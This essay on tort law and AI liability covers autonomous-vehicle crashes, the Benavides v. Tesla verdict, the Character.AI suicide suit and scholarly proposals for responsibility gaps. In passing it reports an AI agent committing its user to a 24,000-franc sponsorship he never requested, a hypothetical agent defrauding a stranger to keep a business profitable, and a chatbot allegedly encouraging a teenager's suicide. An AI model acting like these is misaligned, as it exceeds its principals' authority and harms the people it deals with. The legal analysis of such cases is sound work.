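Tilley starts from the expectation that people in a community will pursue their own aims while taking care not to hurt one another. Taking care requires what she calls sensing, contextualizing and acting. A driver must see the child on the sidewalk, understand that children dart into the road, and slow down. She finds all three requirements in existing negligence rules. Courts expect adults to know how children behave, for example. The rule against spring guns, which fire automatically at intruders, rests on the idea that even an intruder should have the chance of safety that comes from the presence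 of a person who can exercise judgment.

Some people hand over a task to something that cannot pay attention to others. An explosion can bring down a building quickly and cheaply, but it cannot notice a bystander and change course. Tilley argues that anyone who uses explosives gives up the ability to watch out for people nearby, without asking them, to save time or money. In his view, this is a wrong even when explosives are a reasonable way to do the job, and the user should pay for any injury that results.

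She applies the same reasoning to AI. If a machine assists a person who stays in control, the person can still pay attention to others, and courts should ask whether he did so competently. If the machine replaces him, liability should be strict. Drivers who use assistance features would be liable for negligence, while a company that operates fully driverless cars would be strictly liable. She finds support in early automobile cases, in which plaintiffs asked courts to treat cars like dynamite and wild animals. Judges refused because a human driver controlled the car, and a Georgia court remarked that the danger lay in the ferocity of the drivers.

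The theory gives civil recourse theorists a reason for strict liability that does not depend on economics, but it may apply too broadly. Automatic elevators replaced human operators and traffic lights replaced police officers, and it would be strange to say that each installation wronged the public. Tilley answers that once a community accepts a technology, negligence is the right rule. But she warns that widespread use is poor evidence of acceptance, since pedestrians can't choose crosswalks without driverless cars. She offers no test that a judge could use to decide whether a city had accepted driverless taxis, though she criticizes other theorists for a similar omission, failing to say which dangers are extraordinary.

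### The Uber crash in Tempe

Her main example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a four-lane road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 when an Uber test car hit her. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision, but the software assigned her ten labels in all, switching between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's investigation, the software discarded its record of an object's movement whenever the label changed, so it kept losing track of where she was heading. It also could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk.

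The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact. Uber had also programmed it to hold back braking and steering for one second after detecting a hazard, to avoid overreacting to false alarms. By the time that second ended, it was too late to stop.

Tilley treats the Uber crash as a complete delegation of care to a machine. But Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and brake in an emergency. The Safety Board found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to do so because she was looking at her phone, and it also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators. If the test is whether a human could still intervene, this looks like a case for negligence. Tilley could reply that people soon stop watching a car that drives itself. Yet she says elsewhere that drivers' excessive trust in Tesla's assistance software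 does not justify strict liability, and the case of Uber's operator seems no different.

Herzberg's family didn't need a new theory either. A jury could easily have found it careless to test a car on public roads with software that didn't allow for jaywalkers. Tilley's theory would make a difference only if the company had designed and supervised the car well.

She also argues that AI will always struggle to read a social situation as a person would, because algorithms work by correlation and do not live among us. That was a reasonable description of Uber's car, but it fits newer systems poorly. As of 2026, driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities and routinely stop for people who cross in the middle of a block. General-purpose models can predict from a picture of a ball rolling into the street that a child may follow. The comparison with dynamite is also weaker now, because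 a self-driving car revises its plan many times a second, while an explosion cannot be stopped once it begins.

Tilley could still claim that people are owed human attention however well a machine performs. That might be true of a judge or a nurse, but it is less convincing about traffic, where most pedestrians would presumably rather face a machine that stops than a human driver who might not.

### Safer on average

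The difficulty is greatest when a driverless fleet is safer than human drivers overall. Researchers at Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, studied 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel by January 2025. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, the cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The study is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths, because American drivers are involved in only a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

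Suppose human drivers in a city would injure 100 pedestrians a year, and a company's driverless fleet covering the same miles injures eight. One of the eight is a woman crossing in broad daylight, whom any attentive driver would have seen. Another is a man who steps out from behind a parked van, too late for any driver to stop. The company points out that its fleet injures 92 fewer people a year. Has it wronged the woman or the man?

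In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, proposed that a company that proves its machine is safer than a reasonable person should be liable only for negligence, not strictly liable. The jury would compare what the machine did with what a reasonable person would have done in its place. The woman would win and the man would lose, as they would against a human driver. Abbott wants to encourage companies to automate dangerous tasks, and he thinks safe machines should eventually set the standard for people too.

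In a 2019 Virginia Law Review article, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed dropping the question of wrongdoing once highly automated cars are common enough. A fund paid for by manufacturers would compensate people injured by the cars' operation, without requiring them to prove a defect or carelessness. Both pedestrians would receive money but could not bring an ordinary tort suit against the manufacturer. The proposal is modeled on workers' compensation. Congress created a similar program for childhood vaccines, partly because it feared that lawsuits would cause shortages.

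If software disputes are as expensive as Polinsky and Shavell's figures for products liability suggest, many victims would do better under this scheme. But the woman would lose the power to make the company answer for what happened to her. Goldberg and Zipursky consider that a real loss, though a legislature might have good reason to accept it.

Tilley considers the average irrelevant, because the company gave up human attention toward both pedestrians and so wronged both. This is hard to accept in the man's case, since by hypothesis even the most attentive human driver would have hit him too. It is unclear why he should recover damages from a driverless-car company when he would get nothing from a careful human driver.

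Goldberg and Zipursky's theory suggests an answer closer to Abbott's. Treating other people well does not satisfy a duty owed to the woman. A driver with a spotless thirty-year record is still liable if he looks at his phone once and hits someone, and having replaced a worse driver would not be a defense.

Sometimes, though, the average does bear on whether the company wronged her. If a car brakes hard for every shadow, other cars will rear-end it, so engineers have to choose how certain the software must be before it brakes. The woman may have been hit because of a setting that prevents more injuries than it causes. A court can't judge that setting without considering its effects on other people, and if it was a fair compromise between their safety and that of pedestrians like her, the company can reasonably claim that it didn't wrong her. It can't reasonably claim this if she was hit because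 of a plain error that protected nobody, however good the rest of the software is.

### Consumer expectations and malfunction

A victim may find it very hard to prove which of these happened. In 1978 California's highest court let plaintiffs prove a design defect by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that the risks of the design outweighed its benefits. In 1994 the court required the second test whenever the jury needs expert testimony to judge the design. For driving software, that could mean paying engineers to analyze a neural network and propose a better one.

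Geistfeld argued in 2026 that courts should restore the consumer expectations test. The case for it is clearest when a product malfunctions. If a new toaster bursts into flames while making toast, the buyer shouldn't have to propose a safer design to prove it was defective. Courts in many states already let a jury infer a defect from a failure like this. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded.

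A self-driving car that drives into a visible pedestrian in daylight has arguably malfunctioned in the same sense. The woman could then win without finding the faulty line of code, and the fleet's safety record would not defeat her claim. The man behind the van would probably lose, because nobody expects a car to stop instantly. The woman is not a consumer of the car, but California's highest court held in 1969 that bystanders deserve at least as much protection as buyers, because buyers, unlike bystanders, can inspect what they buy.

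Geistfeld rejects civil recourse theory, but his test fits that theory of wrongs well because it depends on what the company led people to rely on. The test is less helpful when people have no settled expectations. People know roughly what a toaster should do, but they may disagree about whether a driverless car should recognize a police officer's hand signals in heavy rain.

### Benavides v. Tesla

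Most cars with driving software still have a human driver, so when one crashes, both the driver and the manufacturer may have wronged the victim. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, switched on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent to look for it, and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked vehicle, killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

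McGee settled separately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings, making Tesla also liable. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

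The verdict fits civil recourse theory well. McGee's carelessness toward the two people at the roadside does not cancel Tesla's wrong to them, because he and Tesla each owed them a separate duty. Tilley's distinction is less useful here. Under it, a court would apply a negligence standard to McGee because he kept control of the car, but the harder question was whether Tesla had sold him a system that made it too easy to stop paying attention.

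Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal to the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026). The Chamber, which supports Tesla, argues that the verdict would create a duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. Electrek reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict thrown out, or at least the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages. If the court counted only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive damages would be about $128 million.

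The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that punishment makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. On Zipursky's account, the driver's larger share of responsibility does not rule out punitive damages, because they depend on how Tesla treated the people it injured. A company can be reckless toward someone even if a driver's carelessness contributed more to the crash. The better question for the appeal is whether the evidence showed recklessness or only a design that the jury thought should have been safer.

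Juries rarely decide such questions. In September 2026, the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reported that Tesla had settled a suit over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck in California with Autopilot on. The crash killed the driver and seriously injured his brother. The settlement terms are confidential. The judge had allowed the family to pursue a claim that the name "Autopilot" and Elon Musk's public statements misled buyers about what the system could do.

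## Who has wronged the victim when an AI system acts on its own

AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision and can do things nobody asked for. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship.

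In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user tells an AI agent to keep his online business profitable, and the agent defrauds a stranger to do it. Under civil recourse theory, the stranger has a claim only if someone breached a duty to her. The agent can't have done so, because it is not a legal person and has no legal duties. Nor can a court order it to pay. The user and the developer may each say that they took care and never expected a fraud.

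Philosophers call such a case a responsibility gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, defines it as a case in which nobody is morally responsible for the harm because nobody seems to have had the necessary control or foresight. Huberman (2020) describes the legal version in *Tort Law, Corrective Justice and the Problem of Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*. Tort law connects a wrongdoer with the person who suffered from the wrong, and that connection seems to be missing when the harm can't be traced to any person's wrongful act.

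Often, however, there is no gap. The user may have told the agent to cheat people, or the developer may have skipped tests that would have revealed its tendency to cheat. Who wronged the stranger is unclear only if everyone involved took reasonable care. Yao reports that a California statute, AB 316, stops defendants from using a system's autonomy as a standalone defense, but a plaintiff must still show that one of them is liable, so the statute does not settle that case.

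### People who use AI to do wrong

When someone uses AI to injure another person, the wrongdoer is clear, but courts may not recognize what he did as a tort. Suppose a man makes a fake sex video of a former colleague and posts it as genuine. If the video were real, she could sue him for public disclosure of private facts. Goldberg and Zipursky (2024), in *A Tort for the Digital Age*, argue that she should be able to sue over the fake too, under the tort of false light. Prominent courts have rejected this tort since the late 1980s, and its critics see it as a vague form of defamation that lets plaintiffs avoid the limits on defamation suits.

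Goldberg and Zipursky reply that false light is much closer to public disclosure than to defamation. They would limit it to highly offensive, widely spread material about private matters that are not newsworthy. If a man can wrong a woman by publishing a true account of her private life, they see no reason to excuse him when the account is made up. They conclude that courts should embrace the tort in an age of deepfakes.

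Goldberg and Zipursky usually extend the law this way, from a wrong that courts already recognize to a closely related one. The method works well for intimate images. It would not help a politician shown taking a bribe in a fake video, because that subject is newsworthy, but he could sue for defamation. Other scholars made the proposals below, which concern AI systems that cause harm without anyone directing it.

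### Careless developers

Even if the developer was careless, the defrauded stranger would probably lose her case today. Negligence law protects people mainly against bodily injury and property damage. Cardozo held in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931) that accountants who carelessly prepared an audit report were not liable in negligence to an outside lender who relied on it. Courts still generally refuse negligence claims for purely financial loss, and they rarely allow them for emotional distress alone. Ramakrishnan calls the result a "remedial black hole". A model could defraud someone, or behave sexually toward a child, and the victim might have no claim against a developer that had done nothing to prevent it.

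He proposes that developers have a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He doesn't want a general duty to avoid causing distress, because a developer might then be liable to users who grieve when it retires a model they are attached to. He also doesn't want a general duty to avoid enabling fraud, because a programmer who teaches a teenager to code shouldn't ordinarily have to answer for the teenager's later scams. The developer's position is different because it made the agent, including its disposition to cheat.

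The nearest precedent he finds is a 2023 decision in which New York's highest court upheld a claim against an investment bank for failing to supervise an employee who defrauded an outsider. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee was likely to commit fraud.

Civil recourse theorists could readily accept this proposal because it starts from wrongs the law already contains, and the duty is to the people the model might defraud or abuse. In the therapist case, Goldberg and Zipursky resisted a new duty to the father because it would conflict with the therapist's loyalty to her patient. A developer has no legitimate loyalty to its customers that would conflict with preventing its models from defrauding strangers.

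Ramakrishnan also proposes that if a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff should be able to take her case to the jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Courts could count a model's behavior as a malfunction if it would be a serious crime or intentional tort for a human, or if it violated a clear expectation of safety. He thinks plaintiffs need this help because they may struggle to find experts willing to testify. Many independent testers of AI models used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, and depend on them for access to the models.

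For civil recourse theory, it matters whether this rule identifies wrongs or merely presumes them. Formally, the jury must still conclude that the developer was careless, and the developer can respond with evidence of its testing. The rule resembles the old doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone was careless. The classic example is a barrel that falls out of a warehouse window onto a passerby.

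The inference is sound only if careful people rarely have such accidents. Suppose half of all developers are careless, and their models encourage suicide 100 times as often as careful developers' models. If people use all the models equally, about 99% of the incidents come from careless developers, so a jury that infers carelessness will rarely be wrong. But if the careless developers' models encourage suicide only twice as often, a third of the incidents come from careful developers. It's hard to know which assumption is closer to the truth, because even careful developers can't yet reliably prevent their models from misbehaving.

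Ramakrishnan introduces the rule as a way for plaintiffs to recover without establishing fault, which suggests that it would sometimes work as a presumption. Because the developer has most of the evidence about its own care, this seems acceptable if judges tell juries that they may find for the developer. If juries held developers liable after every malfunction regardless of the evidence, the rule would in effect become strict liability.

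### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known case of this kind concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind it, Character Technologies, for negligence and products liability, among other claims. She alleged that it owed young users a duty to design the chatbot with reasonable care and to warn of its dangers.

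In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to hold, at that stage, that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech. She also allowed products liability claims based on the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A court ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the decision established only that the company could have wronged the boy.

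Yao uses the court papers to construct a case of what he calls "autonomous drift", in which a companion chatbot's aims change over many conversations until it encourages a vulnerable user to harm himself, though nobody told it to. But people at the company chose to offer the chatbot to teenagers and decided what safeguards it should have, even if nobody chose its words. If those choices were careless, the company wronged the user, and there is no responsibility gap. Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, evidence that the chatbot had encouraged the suicide would be enough to get the case to a jury.

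His wider duty of care would matter more to a child who survived. Garcia's claim concerned a death, which negligence law plainly covers. A child who suffered severe distress but no physical injury would have a much weaker claim under existing law, even if the chatbot had behaved the same way.

Garcia agreed in January 2026 to settle her claims against Character Technologies and Google, so no jury decided whether either company had wronged her son. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), it had faced multiple suits from families who said their children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its platform.

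Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company. People the company injured can still file claims with the bankruptcy court, but unless insurance covers them, they usually share whatever remains after the secured lenders are paid. If $10 million remained for $100 million of such claims, a family with a $1 million claim would receive $100,000. Suits against a solvent defendant such as Google can usually continue.

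The business may survive without its debts, because buyers in bankruptcy can often take a company's assets free of old claims. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, it planned to sell some of its assets to Disney for $20 million, according to KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general told the court that any sale must address child safety and privacy. Such terms would protect future users more than the families who had already sued. Those families keep their legal claims but may never get to make the company answer for its conduct at trial. For Goldberg and Zipursky, missing that opportunity is a loss in itself, apart from the money.

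### When everyone was careful

The agent might defraud the stranger even if the developer tested it thoroughly and the user supervised it sensibly. Huberman (2021) argues in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* that whoever deployed the agent should then be liable, as an employer is for an employee's torts. The deployer may be the user or the company that distributes the system.

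Huberman starts from an anomaly. A person who does a job carelessly is liable for the harm, but someone who reasonably hands the job to a machine that makes the same mistake may not be. Employers can't escape liability by handing work to employees. In a 1968 case, a drunken Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, and the ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay, although nobody could have foreseen exactly what he would do, because the court saw such accidents as characteristic of running a ship with a crew. Huberman thinks machines that act independently carry similar characteristic risks, and that those who deploy them for their own purposes should answer for the resulting harm.

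This would make deployers liable only if the machine behaved worse than a reasonable person would have in its place, as under Abbott's test. Huberman calls the machines "pure legal agents", meaning their conduct can make someone else liable although they have no rights or duties themselves. He says this is a legal classification that implies nothing about whether machines have minds.

His argument rests on corrective justice, so he needs to show that the loss is attributable to the deployer, who then has a duty to repair it. Under civil recourse theory, the stranger instead needs to show that someone violated her right. An employee who defrauds her violates that right, and his employer must answer for the wrong. A machine can't violate a legal duty because it has none, so the deployer seems to be answering for a wrong that nobody committed.

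The most promising repair is to treat the duty as the deployer's own. A company that puts a car on the road would owe pedestrians a duty not to injure them through driving that falls below the standard of a reasonable driver, whether a person or a machine is driving. The machine's conduct would then determine whether the company had breached that duty. This fits what Goldberg and Zipursky say about the cannery that carefully inspects its cans and still sells one with a nail in it. It also avoids Tilley's claim that handing over the task is itself the wrong. Civil recourse theorists would add that the deployer owes no compensation until the victim sues and wins, and would see no basis for punitive damages against a deployer that had been careful.

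Ramakrishnan objects to vicarious liability on several grounds. An employer is liable only for torts connected with the employee's job. If an AI agent sent to buy party supplies defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange, it has arguably acted outside its job. A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download no longer controls it, so the model isn't acting on the developer's behalf when it later defames someone.

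He also thinks asking whether the model was careful can distract courts from asking whether the developer was. Suppose a chatbot reasonably relies on a faulty database that its developer supplied, and tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible. The chatbot was careful, but the developer may not have been. Or suppose a user tells one chatbot that she is suicidal, and a week later a different chatbot from the same company tells her which nearby buildings are tall. The company had a warning even though the second chatbot did not, and it should make no difference which of the company's models she used.

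These examples show that vicarious liability can't replace negligence. They are a weaker objection to the view that it should supplement negligence when everyone was careful. A more serious objection to that view is that often no reasonable person exists to compare the machine with. We know how a reasonable driver behaves at a stop sign, but no human does the job of a general-purpose assistant that runs a house and causes a fire. And if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, its error rate will match theirs, so comparing it with them will never show that it was careless.

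Ramakrishnan concedes that intentional wrongs are easier, since we can recognize a fraud without knowing how often a reasonable person would make a mistake. So Huberman's approach works fairly well for the defrauded stranger and for ordinary traffic accidents, but less well for harms that have no close human equivalent.

Kiener denies that there is a gap in moral responsibility. He adapts Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. It would be callous for the driver to shrug this off as bad luck. Kiener argues that the driver is morally answerable to the parents, because he caused a kind of harm that drivers have an obligation to guard against. Even if he took every precaution, he must acknowledge his part in the harm and explain what he did. The engineers, testers, safety consultants and users of an autonomous vehicle that kills someone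 may all be answerable in the same way. Even a small contribution is enough, so the problem is that many people are responsible.

This seems right about what decent people would do after an accident, and it resembles the idea that victims may call others to account. But it would not give the stranger a tort claim. Kiener distinguishes answerability from strict liability and accepts that an answerable person can avoid legal redress by showing that they took due care. The stranger might therefore be entitled to explanations from 50 people without being entitled to damages from any of them.

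A compensation fund, by contrast, would pay the victim without identifying a wrongdoer. Civil recourse theorists have little reason to object when there is no wrong to redress. They object to funds that also replace claims against careless companies, as Abraham and Rabin's fund for automated vehicles would. A legislature could meet this objection by paying victims promptly and still letting them sue anyone they believe was careless. This would give up some of the savings in legal costs. Deciding who should contribute to the fund would also be harder for general-purpose agents than for cars, whose miles and crashes are easy to count.

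### Whom people blame

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how ordinary people assign fault when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors and gave each one two of four stories, which involved a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

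About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one story, and 97 of 389 usable answers gave it some fault. In 71 of those 97 answers (73%), some of the system's share went to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the deployer, when the system dropped out in the second round. One participant first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system, then 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court reduced her damages by her share of the fault, this change would cost her $15,000.

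The 73% figure is partly a result of arithmetic, because removing the AI system and scaling up everyone else's share in proportion also increases the victim's and the user's shares. After Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this, only 27% of the answers still shifted blame toward the victim or the user. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI system still included, so some of the answers may have changed only because people reconsidered.

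The experiment gives some support to Huberman's worry that victims will bear the losses that machines cause. It also suggests that most people don't find these cases puzzling, since nearly two-thirds of participants never blamed the AI system. One participant wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." But participants had to assign all the fault to someone, so we can't tell from the study how many would have said that nobody was to blame.

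Nguyen and colleagues recommend that when a careless deployer and a careless user together cause harm, the victim be able to collect her full damages from either. This would protect her if blame shifted to a user with no money, but not in the 23 answers where blame shifted only to the victim.

### Harms to nobody in particular

Some harms from AI would remain outside tort law even if courts adopted all of these proposals. Suppose fake videos become so common that people stop believing real ones. A woman whose face appears in a fake may have a claim. Everyone else is also harmed by no longer being able to trust real videos, but none of them can show that their own rights were violated, as the proper-plaintiff principle requires.

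This is different from a small wrong to many people. If a company's agent cheats a million customers out of $2 each, it has taken money from every one of them, and they can combine their claims in a class action. It also differs from a wrong whose victims can't be identified. If a chatbot's careless medical advice raises the number of deaths from a disease from 1,000 to 1,010, ten people may have been wronged, but no family can show that its relative was one of them.

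Deterrence theorists can treat all three cases alike, because they can add up the losses and charge whoever caused them. Goldberg and Zipursky can't do this for the loss of trust in video, because a harm can be serious without wronging anyone in particular. The law of public nuisance has long made a similar distinction. If someone blocks a highway, a public official can sue to clear it, but a private person can generally sue only if she suffered a special injury of her own. Civil recourse theorists can likewise leave the flood of fake videos to legislatures and regulators.
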